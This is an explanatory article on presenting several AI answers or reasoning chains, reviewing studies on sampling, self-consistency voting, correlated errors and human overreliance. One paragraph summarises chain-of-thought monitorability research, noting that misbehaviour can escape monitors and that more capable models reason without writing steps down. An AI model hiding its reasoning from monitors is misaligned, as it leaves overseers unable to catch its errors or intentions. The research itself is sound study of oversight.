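# Showing several lines of AI reasoning instead of one answer, and whether it helps people check the result

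## What a single answer hides and what a checker needs to know

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they normally return one answer to a question even though the same model could have reached a different answer by another route. Researchers have tried to show people those other routes by printing two or three answers side by side, having AI systems argue for opposing answers, listing the options an AI agent passed over, or mapping the computations inside the model. They hope that someone who sees more than one route can better judge whether the answer is right.

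Take an invented case. A patient has to take a tablet every eight hours, the first at 8 am on Monday and the last at 8 am on Wednesday, and asks a model how many tablets to buy. The patient asks five times, in five fresh conversations. Three times the answer is 6, with a line of working: 48 hours divided by 8. Twice the answer is 7, with the doses listed one by one. The right answer is 7, because the division counts the gaps between doses and misses the first tablet. (A strong model in 2026 would probably get this right every time. The example is easy on purpose, so that a reader can check it.)

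A patient who asks only once will probably see 6, with working that looks fine. The screen doesn't show that the model also produces 7, or that the two answers differ over the tablet at the start. The patient also can't tell whether the model got 6 from the division it shows or in some other way. Seeing all five answers would reveal the disagreement and point to the disputed tablet. It would not show how the model reached any of them, or settle which number to believe. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer, also returns 6.

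### How a language model produces an answer

Models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an engineering report from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes how a model chooses each one. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. It draws only from the most likely tokens, taking enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

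A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula. If the model assigns token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ its probability is

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the tablet answer reaches a point with only two possible continuations. At a temperature of 1, the one leading to the division has a probability of 60% and the one leading to the list of doses has 40%. At 0.5 the split becomes about 69 to 31, and at 2 about 55 to 45. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the likelier continuation approaches 100%. An early draw like this one strongly affects the rest of the answer because every later token depends on it. After "48 divided by 8", for example, the next number is almost certain to be 6. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*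 (2025) calls this path-dependence and points out that it allows a model to give inconsistent answers to the same question even when the context is the same.

Each output drawn this way is a sample. If the odds in the tablet case really are three to two, and the runs are independent, two samples will disagree 48% of the time. Three samples will include both answers 72% of the time, and five will include both 91%.

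Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* explains that the scores can fluctuate between identical requests because servers process requests in batches, where the other requests affect the result, and because successive requests may go to different chips. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these fluctuations on several kinds of hardware and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, where the choice of token is already uncertain.

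How much this matters depends on the task. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) asked small models the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly and found low consistency in the answers. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had a milder result with GPT-5, an OpenAI model that gives users no temperature setting. Over three runs of the same task, the success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements. A steady average can hide changes in the individual answers that users see.

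Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes these chains as a standard feature of modern reasoning models. The written steps can affect the answer, since each one shapes the text that follows, but a model need not write out its whole calculation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends reading the chains for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that some misbehaviour will go undetected and that the method may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down, and expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their chains.

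### Three things called a reasoning pathway

A reasoning pathway is a route from a question to an answer. The term can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

Written chains of reasoning are the most familiar. The division and the list of doses are two alternative chains, and anyone can look for more by asking the AI again.

The series of choices an agent makes is another kind of pathway. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code. An agent told to order the tablets might do the sum itself, look up the leaflet or message the pharmacist. The alternatives are the options it did not choose, which a log of its actions leaves out.

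Inside the network, many components work at the same time to produce a single token. In the tablet case, some might carry out the division while others raise the probability of numbers that often appear near the phrase "every eight hours", and both could contribute to the same 6. Researchers map parts of this activity with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal features influenced one another and the output on one prompt.

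Showing one kind of pathway reveals little about the others. Five written chains give a fair idea of what the model might write, but little idea of the parallel computations that produced any one of them. A perfect map of the computation behind one answer would cover only the draws that happened. If the draw at the fork had gone the other way, the rest of the text would have come from computations not on the map. An agent can also choose the leaflet over the pharmacist without writing down why.

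*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Half of them saw only the model's overall verdict. The other half also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the technical specifications. The researchers obtained the three verdicts from separate calls to the model, and the call for the overall verdict used the photographs and specifications afresh. The two extra verdicts were therefore separate answers, each based on part of the evidence, though they are easy to mistake for steps towards the overall one. Participants could not learn from them how the model had weighed the photographs when it also had the specifications.

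### What a checker has to establish

Auditability is how well an outside person can establish the facts about an output. It comes down to three questions:

1. Is the answer right?
2. What caused it?
3. Would a second checker reach the same finding?

A good answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. A pharmacist can confirm that 7 is right by counting on their fingers, without knowing how the model got there. An engineer might trace a 6 back to a division step but not notice that it is wrong, because they have never thought about doses.

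Faithfulness is how closely a stated explanation matches what actually caused the output. A chain can be faithful but wrong, as when the model really did get its answer by dividing 48 by 8. If the patient had mentioned that a friend bought 7, the model might output 7 for that reason and print a list of doses that played no part in its answer. That chain would be right but unfaithful.

Agreement between checkers is a separate matter. If two people check the same five chains, one may report an arithmetic slip and the other an ambiguous question, in which case the finding depends partly on who did the checking. Agreement would not prove them right, since both could overlook the first tablet. Monitorability is closely related to auditability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, defines monitorability as the degree to which people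 can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This definition covers correctness and some of the question of cause, but it does not require two monitors to reach the same conclusion.

### Accepting and rejecting answers

A person can accept or reject an AI system's advice, and the advice can be right or wrong. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on the four resulting cases.

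| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong or misleading. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone short of time, for example, may accept advice they do not much trust. Appropriate reliance means accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that the person must be able to tell right output from wrong. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will be correct most of the time without showing this ability.

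Under these definitions, whether a decision was good depends on how it turned out. Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that this makes the verdict on a person's behaviour depend on luck. They propose asking instead whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person. If so, deferring to it was sensible even if the advice proved wrong. That seems a fair way to judge a policy of deferring, but the outcome is a better measure of whether a display helped somebody spot a particular error.

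It is tempting to suppose that a more sceptical user is a better checker. The arithmetic in Schoeffer and colleagues shows why this fails. Suppose an AI system gives 100 yes-or-no recommendations and 70 are right. A person who accepts them all makes 70 correct decisions. Now suppose the person becomes warier and accepts only 70 of them, but cannot tell good advice from bad. On average they accept 49 of the right recommendations and reject 9 of the wrong ones, which makes 58 correct decisions. If they accept only 50, they get 50. In general, if the AI is right with probability $p$ and the person accepts a share $A$ of its advice blindly, the expected accuracy is

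$$A\,p+(1-A)(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 0.7, refusing ten recommendations at random leads to four fewer correct decisions, on average, than accepting them. But a person who accepts 70 of 100 recommendations could make anywhere from 40 to 100 correct decisions, depending on which 70 they accept, so we can tell almost nothing about their judgement from the acceptance rate alone.

Decisions can also improve mostly because people accept more advice, not because they check it better, as the used-car experiment shows. The advice there was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the overall verdict made correct decisions in 61.8% of trials, compared with 66.9% for people who saw the separate verdicts with written explanations. Mishra and colleagues report that acceptance of right advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. When the two groups' acceptance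 rates are put into the formula above, blind acceptance alone accounts for about 4.6 of the 5.1 points gained. Across the whole experiment, participants rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they would have made more correct decisions by accepting everything.

A study that reports only accuracy, or only trust, doesn't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Studies that do measure appropriate reliance have mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 of them and counted seven in which the intervention helped, five in which it did harm and six with no explicit effect. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), one recurring problem is that an intervention that reduces overreliance can also increase underreliance. Its example is the cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they accept advice.

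### The case for showing alternatives, and the case against

Disagreement between samples is an easily noticed warning. A patient who sees both 6 and 7 knows that at least one is wrong, even without medical or mathematical training. Alternatives can also reveal an assumption. The division looks complete on its own, but a patient who compares it with the list of doses may ask whether the first tablet counts. People can often settle a small question like that even when they could not have checked the whole answer from scratch.

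But several answers take longer to read than one, and readers might better spend that time checking the facts. Two answers shown side by side also look equally likely, even if the model produces one of them only once in a hundred runs. And a fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade a reader to reject a correct one they would otherwise have accepted.

Showing people that verdicts agree can also mislead them. On listings where the photograph and specification verdicts matched, Mishra and colleagues found that displaying them cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. Matching verdicts didn't make the advice more likely to be correct, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Where the verdicts conflicted, displaying them made no difference. This is weaker evidence against showing alternatives than it seems, because conflict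 didn't predict errors in this experiment either, so people lost nothing by ignoring it.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of people who answered questions with help from two AI systems. Teams switched to the correct answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, but only 45% of the time when the systems disagreed and one was right. Teams that started out correct were misled in 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. Samples from a single model are likely to share mistakes because they come from the same training. For example, if the model never counted the first tablet, all five runs would return 6.

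## Giving readers two or three answers instead of one

The simplest way to show alternative answers is to ask the model the same question more than once and give the reader every answer. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 252 people, using passages from the September 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. Current models would make fewer of the mistakes the study relied on, but the way people read two conflicting answers has probably changed less.

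The researchers first looked at how ChatGPT's answers differ. They took 20 questions that people often get wrong, then repeated, reworded or challenged each one to get 60 pairs of answers. The most common difference was wording. Some pairs agreed on the main answer but gave different or additional supporting details. Other pairs had conflicting main answers, and the researchers focused their experiment on these because they seemed most likely to affect what readers thought of the AI.

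### The Nobel laureate experiment

The researchers asked every participant which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the United Kingdom, which only about a fifth of people in a pilot study knew or guessed. ChatGPT had produced one passage naming the United Kingdom and another naming Germany. The researchers edited the passages to make the same supporting points, one about British institutions and the other about German ones. They then prepared two paraphrases of each, giving them three correct passages and three incorrect ones.

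Participants gave their own answer first. They then read one, two or three passages and answered three comprehension questions, one each about the main answer, a detail that varied with it and a detail common to all the passages. They also rated how capable the AI was. There were 14 groups of 18 people, one for each possible sequence of right and wrong passages (two sequences for one passage, four for two passages and eight for three).

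In a regression that held other factors fixed, conflicts between passages lowered people's rating of the AI's capability by 0.16 of a standard deviation and raised their comprehension score by 0.13. In separate analyses, the comprehension gain was 0.11 and statistically significant for pairs of passages, but there was no gain for sets of three. Lee and colleagues suggest that a conflict makes people read more carefully, but that a third passage adds so much reading that they start to skim.

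Raw comprehension scores barely differed between people who read agreeing passages and people who read conflicting ones. But the agreeing group included both people who had read only right passages and people who had read only wrong ones. Scores rose with the share of right passages, so the researchers seem to have marked answers against the facts. If so, someone who accurately repeated a wrong passage would have lost marks. The researchers tried to remove this effect with a regression that held fixed the share of right passages and whether the first one was right. It also adjusted for age, gender, whether the person knew the answer beforehand and how confident they were.

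Two passages conflict exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so readers of conflicting pairs can't be compared with readers who saw the same share of right passages without a conflict. They saw the right answer once, which is better than never and worse than twice, and the regression cannot separate that from the effect of the conflict. Sets of three allow a fairer comparison, since a set with a right majority can be unanimous or split. The comprehension gain disappeared in sets of three.

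Lee and colleagues also compared the number of passages directly by resampling their data to imitate models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. At every accuracy level, two passages improved comprehension relative to one. Three made it worse, though the harm faded near the top of the accuracy range. They recommend showing one answer if the model is right more than 90% of the time and two if it is less accurate. But the advantage of two passages grew as the simulated model became more accurate, which is odd if conflict between passages helps readers. At 98% accuracy, about 96% of pairs would have two right passages and no conflict to notice. Reading the right answer twice might help, or the 18 people in that group might just have been good at the test.

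### Who changed their answer

A more telling measure is whether people gave up their own answer for the AI's. When the three answers in a set disagreed, the researchers counted the majority answer as the AI's. The table covers only participants whose first answer differed from the AI's.

| Passages shown | Switched from a wrong answer to a right one | Switched from a right answer to a wrong one |
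|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two that agreed | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 |
| Three that agreed | 11 of 12 | 8 of 9 |
| Three that disagreed | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When people saw one passage, or several that agreed, 54 of 57 (95%) switched to the AI's answer, and 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer gave it up. When the three passages disagreed, 38 of 54 (70%) followed the majority, and 11 of the 16 who had started with the right answer gave it up. The groups are small, but the difference in how many people followed the AI is probably not due to chance.

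However, readers did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With one passage or agreeing passages, they switched to a right answer in 36 of 38 cases and to a wrong one in 18 of 19, or about 95% for both. With conflicting passages, the rates were 71% and 69%. Conflict made readers more reluctant to switch in either direction, which kept some from giving up a right answer and others from correcting a wrong one.

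Some participants may have switched answers without changing their minds. They gave their final answer as part of a reading test, so a person who still believed the answer was the United Kingdom might have written "Germany" because the passage said so. This could explain why almost everyone who read a single passage gave its answer, and why people answered more independently after reading conflicting passages, which gave them no single obvious answer to repeat.

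The table also leaves out pairs of passages that disagreed, even though the researchers favour that display. A split pair has no majority, so the researchers could not say which answer counted as following the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of measuring reliance by agreement, since a language model can support several options at once, for example when researchers have it argue for opposing answers. For split pairs, it would make more sense to record how often people pick the right answer and compare that with the 50% they could get by guessing.

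### Counting votes

Many participants dealt with three passages by counting. One was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". In this experiment counting was useless by design, because half of the split sets had a wrong majority. With a real model it can work well. If the model gives the right answer to a question with probability $p$, and there is only one wrong answer it might give instead, the majority of three independent samples is right with probability

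$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 0.7, this comes to 78%, which is better than a single sample. When $p$ is 0.4, as in the tablet example, it comes to 35%, and five samples lower it to 32%. Voting strengthens the model's existing tendency to get a question right or wrong, and a reader who doesn't know the answer usually doesn't know which tendency the model has.

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people at Harvard, mostly graduate students, a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers. One of the sets had similar passages highlighted. Five participants worked on a logic puzzle that asks which of three unrelated people has an elder brother. Keira has a brother and is the eldest child in her family. Clarissa has a brother and is the youngest in her family. Olive has a sister and is also the youngest in her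 family.

The answer must be Clarissa, but in one of the sets of ten, eight answers begin by naming Keira. A reader who went with the majority would be wrong. However, the reasoning that follows in five of those eight includes the fact that Keira's brother must be younger than she is, which rules her out. Someone who read the reasons would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

Participants filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the AI seemed. The number of answers had no significant effect on any of these, though with 19 people the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. In interviews, several participants said they had used the answers to check one another. One, whose question was whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said they wouldn't even look it up if the main answer kept coming back the same. Another, who saw varied answers about who invented the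 light bulb, thought the variety showed wide knowledge. Swoopes and colleagues ask what happens when the wrong answer is the more common one. Their results concern people's impressions of the AI and don't show how many people solved the puzzle.

A larger experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), did measure correct decisions. It gave people one, three or five AI advisers. These were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of tests, with explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each adviser was right on 35 of the 50 cases. In the main study, 260 people in Japan predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

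Participants were more accurate with three advisers than with one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dates rose from 64% to 68%, which was still below the 70% a participant would have scored by copying a single adviser every time. Three advisers made no reliable difference on reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task.

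The effect of a dissenting adviser looks much like the result for the Nobel question. When three advisers unanimously backed a wrong answer, participants whose first answer was right kept it 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one adviser dissented, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. But dissent also made participants whose first answer was wrong less likely to accept a correct majority. They switched 54% to 90% of the time when the advisers were unanimous and 31% to 46% of the time when one dissented. When participants had initially disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was slightly lower with a dissenter on all three tasks, although the difference was significant only for incomes.

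Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that systems should show minority views because they reduce the pressure to conform. Their results are stronger evidence that minority views reduce this pressure than that systems should show them. Less conformity helps only when the majority is wrong often enough, and in this experiment the people who resisted the majority lost about as much as they gained.

### Contradictions inside one answer

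A reader can also come across a conflict within a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied this in a preregistered experiment, fixing their design and analysis before collecting data. In August 2024 they gave 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half of the answers were right, half came with an explanation, and half came with links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

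| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column follows from the other two because right and wrong answers were equally common. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but even with sources people did little better than chance. Of the 308 people given sources, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may simply click more, so the links may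 not explain the whole difference.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking AI-generated answers against a document: the full document, passages retrieved by a search tool, and an AI explanation. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document, and the quality of their work was comparable. They were also quick with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

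Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it was not. This is limited evidence that showing conflicts helps people check answers, because the contradictions arose by accident in three particular questions and none appeared in an explanation for a right answer. People might have been just as quick to reject a right answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

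*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how short videos about AI change people's beliefs. Its second study, in August 2025, also had 604 people answer questions with Theta's help, using the same task as the earlier experiment. This time, contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers. In one right answer, Theta says that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, then says that the government has banned diving there, then recommends a tour.

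Contradictions reduced agreement with Theta from 85.2% to 62.3%. Participants also became less confident and spent about 20 seconds longer on each question. Their accuracy was 45.1% with consistent answers and 44.9% with contradictory ones. Half of Theta's answers were right, so participants could only have scored higher by judging better which ones to accept, and the extra time and doubt did not improve their judgement.

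Contradictions can still be a useful warning. In the material that Kim and colleagues collected, they appeared only in wrong answers, and if that holds generally, people are right to be suspicious of them. Chen and colleagues deliberately removed the link between contradictions and errors, so noticing a contradiction could not help people identify wrong answers. Together, the two experiments suggest that people treat a contradiction as a reason for general doubt, which helps only to the extent that contradictions accompany errors. The same applies to disagreement between separate answers. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which a second opinion that disagreed with an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was right.

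### Trying this with current models

Nobody seems to have repeated the Nobel laureate experiment with a 2026 model. One obstacle is that some current models rarely change their answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models answer survey questions as if they were particular people, ten times for each person. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means no more than chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.97. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on another. These figures are only a rough guide, because the questions asked for opinions rather than facts and the temperature was 0.2, which suppresses variation. Still, a reader who asks a very consistent model for three answers may get the same one three times, even if it is wrong.

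Using several different models can add variety. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a small test in which 18 graduate students each worked through six questions with reasoning from four language models. The majority answer was wrong for half of the questions, so participants could not do well by trusting it. The researchers also asked where the logic of the disagreeing attempts diverged, which none of the larger experiments did. This comes closer to what a checker needs to do, which in the tablet example was to notice the disputed first dose.

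## Comparing several solutions to flag errors in one

The participants who counted passages in the Nobel laureate experiment were doing by hand what a computer can do automatically. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, called the automatic version self-consistency. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a question, along with a few worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.
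2. Sample many chains of thought, each starting afresh from the question.
3. Read the final answer off each chain and return the most common one.

If chain $i$ out of $m$ ends in the answer $a_i$, the method returns

$$\hat{a}=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when a chain ends in $a$ and 0 when it doesn't, so the formula picks the answer that the most chains reach.

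In one test question, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find how far he rode between the stops. When PaLM, a Google model, always took the most likely next token, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. The other placed the second stop at mile 45, then subtracted 20.

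Taking a vote among the answers from 40 chains of reasoning per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Most of the gain usually came from the first five or ten chains. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the chain, adjusted for length. Accuracy was almost the same (74.1%), because the model gave similar probabilities to right and wrong chains.

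One explanation for the gain from choosing the most common answer is that sound reasoning tends to lead to the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. If so, the right answer can win without a majority, for example with 40% of the votes against six wrong answers with 10% each.

Self-consistency only works when a program can tell whether two answers match, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays. It also discards everything except the most common answer, so a user would see 25 with no sign that some chains had ended in 40. And agreement on the answer doesn't show that the reasoning is correct. One of PaLM's chains correctly concluded that Albany, Georgia, is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but gave population figures that were not quite right.

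### What agreement proves

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one 70% of the time. The probability that most of five independent samples are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^{k}\,0.3^{5-k}=0.837$$

Voting across five samples raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. But accuracy stays at 70% if all five samples always make the same errors.

Voting can make results worse, as in the tablet example. Separate runs on the same question are independent, but a model's chance of being right varies from question to question. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the rest. A single run is right 70% of the time on average, but a majority vote of five runs is right only 65.9% of the time.

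*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If each of $N$ samples is right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between pairs of samples, the share of samples that are right has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

As $N$ grows, the variance shrinks towards zero if $\rho$ is 0, but levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$ if $\rho$ is positive. $N$ correlated samples give the same variance as $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. In the example with easy and hard questions, $\rho$ is about 0.43, so five samples are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to only 2.3.

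Wang and colleagues found that reasoning chains agreed more on questions the model got right, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined how reliable this sign is, using 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. 53 people had collected the samples as part of a graduate computer science course, with 50 for each question they ran. The questions came from AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each.

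Agreement between samples predicted correctness only weakly. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement barely helped identify correct answers.

These samples came from prompts that did not ask for written reasoning, but Wang and colleagues designed self-consistency for chains of thought. Agreement was a more useful signal when the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reasoned in writing, though 28% of its high-agreement answers were still wrong, compared with 42% of its answers overall.

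Some of the agreement depended more on the order of the options than on their meaning. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in every order for only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%.

Using different models only partly protects against shared errors. Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Chance would produce about five such matches, even after allowing for each model's preference for certain answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 matched on 6 of 12, which could be chance. The answer key may also be wrong on a few questions, which would make models that agreed on the correct answer appear to share an error.

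*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found shared errors across a much larger collection of models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one dataset and 60% in another, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so a more accurate model does not necessarily give a more useful second opinion.

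In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Giving weak models the same vote as strong ones may explain part of the shortfall. Shared errors also contributed, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

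### What current products disclose

Some AI companies now offer modes that run several lines of reasoning at once. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5 (OpenAI, 2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning that it runs computations in parallel while working on an answer. *Using GPT-5.6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes pro mode as applying more model work to a request before returning a single final answer, but does not explain whether that work consists of separate attempts.

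OpenAI offers the same mode on its GPT-6 models. Developers pay for all the tokens it uses, but they can read only the merged answer, not the reasoning tokens that went into it. In another feature, still in testing, one copy of GPT-5.6 splits a task among several others and combines their results. Because the copies divide the work, they don't necessarily produce alternative answers to the same question.

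Google also uses parallel reasoning. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) describes a mode that explores several hypotheses simultaneously, but it is less clear how much of this users can see.

Even the amount of work a model does can be hard to find out. The news site The Decoder noticed that an OpenAI paper gave average token counts for the standard models (about 33,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting) but not for the Pro versions. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they had no comparable count.

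Users can still repeat the question, but this reveals disagreement only if the answers vary. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, warn that self-consistency and similar methods perform much worse when developers make a model give the same output every time. Users who don't repeat the question have to judge one answer by whatever justification comes with it.

### Measuring whether a justification helps

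A justification can persuade readers without helping them spot errors. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure called error verifiability, which is how well a justification lets a reader tell a correct answer from an incorrect one.

Their method collects two verdicts on each answer. For one, the rater sees only the question and the answer. For the other, the rater also sees the justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether the verdict without the justification was correct. They then work out how often the verdict with the justification is correct in each group, and take the mean:

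$$v_{\text{bal}}=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{FP}}+v_{\text{TN}}+v_{\text{FN}}+v_{\text{TP}}\right)$$

| Group | Answer | Verdict without the justification | Score of a rater who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_{\text{FP}}$ | Wrong | Accept | 0 |
| $v_{\text{TN}}$ | Wrong | Reject | 0 |
| $v_{\text{FN}}$ | Right | Reject | 1 |
| $v_{\text{TP}}$ | Right | Accept | 1 |

A rater who accepts everything scores 0.5 however good the model is, whereas their ordinary accuracy would match the model's. A rater who rejects everything, or who ignores the justification and repeats their earlier verdict, also scores 0.5. To score higher, raters have to use the justification to correct their mistakes without reversing too many verdicts that were already correct.

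In the tablet example, a patient might accept the answer 6 before seeing any working. The line "48 divided by 8" would probably not change their mind, which would count as a failure in the $v_{\text{FP}}$ group. A justification that drew attention to the first tablet might change their mind.

Zhu and colleagues asked 19 university students who had passed a test of mathematics and English to judge answers to problems from MATH500, a set of competition-level mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight from the answer alone and eight with the justification. They had at most four minutes for each and could not use paper or a calculator.

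The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% of the time when they also saw the justification. The gap is about four judgements out of roughly 150, so it is not good evidence that justifications do harm, but there is no sign that they helped either. Many of these students could presumably solve the problems themselves, and people who can't might benefit more from a justification.

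For the rest of their experiments, Zhu and colleagues used three small AI models as raters: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They compared the models' ratings with the students' using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the settings they chose, kappa was 0.48 without the justification and 0.50 with it. They call this high agreement, but it is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

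The AI raters also seem to have benefited from justifications in a way that the students did not. When the raters had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, a justification raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. It supplied working that they had no chance to do themselves. A method that makes justifications more useful to these raters may therefore be less helpful to a person who can solve the problem.

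### Why accuracy is not enough

Zhu and colleagues used the AI raters to compare seven models on five sets of questions. They found that the more accurate models did not generally give justifications that were easier to check. On GSM8K, the small model OLMo2-7B was less accurate than DeepSeek-V3 (75.4% against 95.9%) but had a higher error verifiability score (0.760 against 0.569).

The difference came mainly from wrong answers. When raters had accepted a wrong answer without seeing its justification, OLMo2-7B's justifications led them to correctly reject it 46.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% for DeepSeek-V3's.

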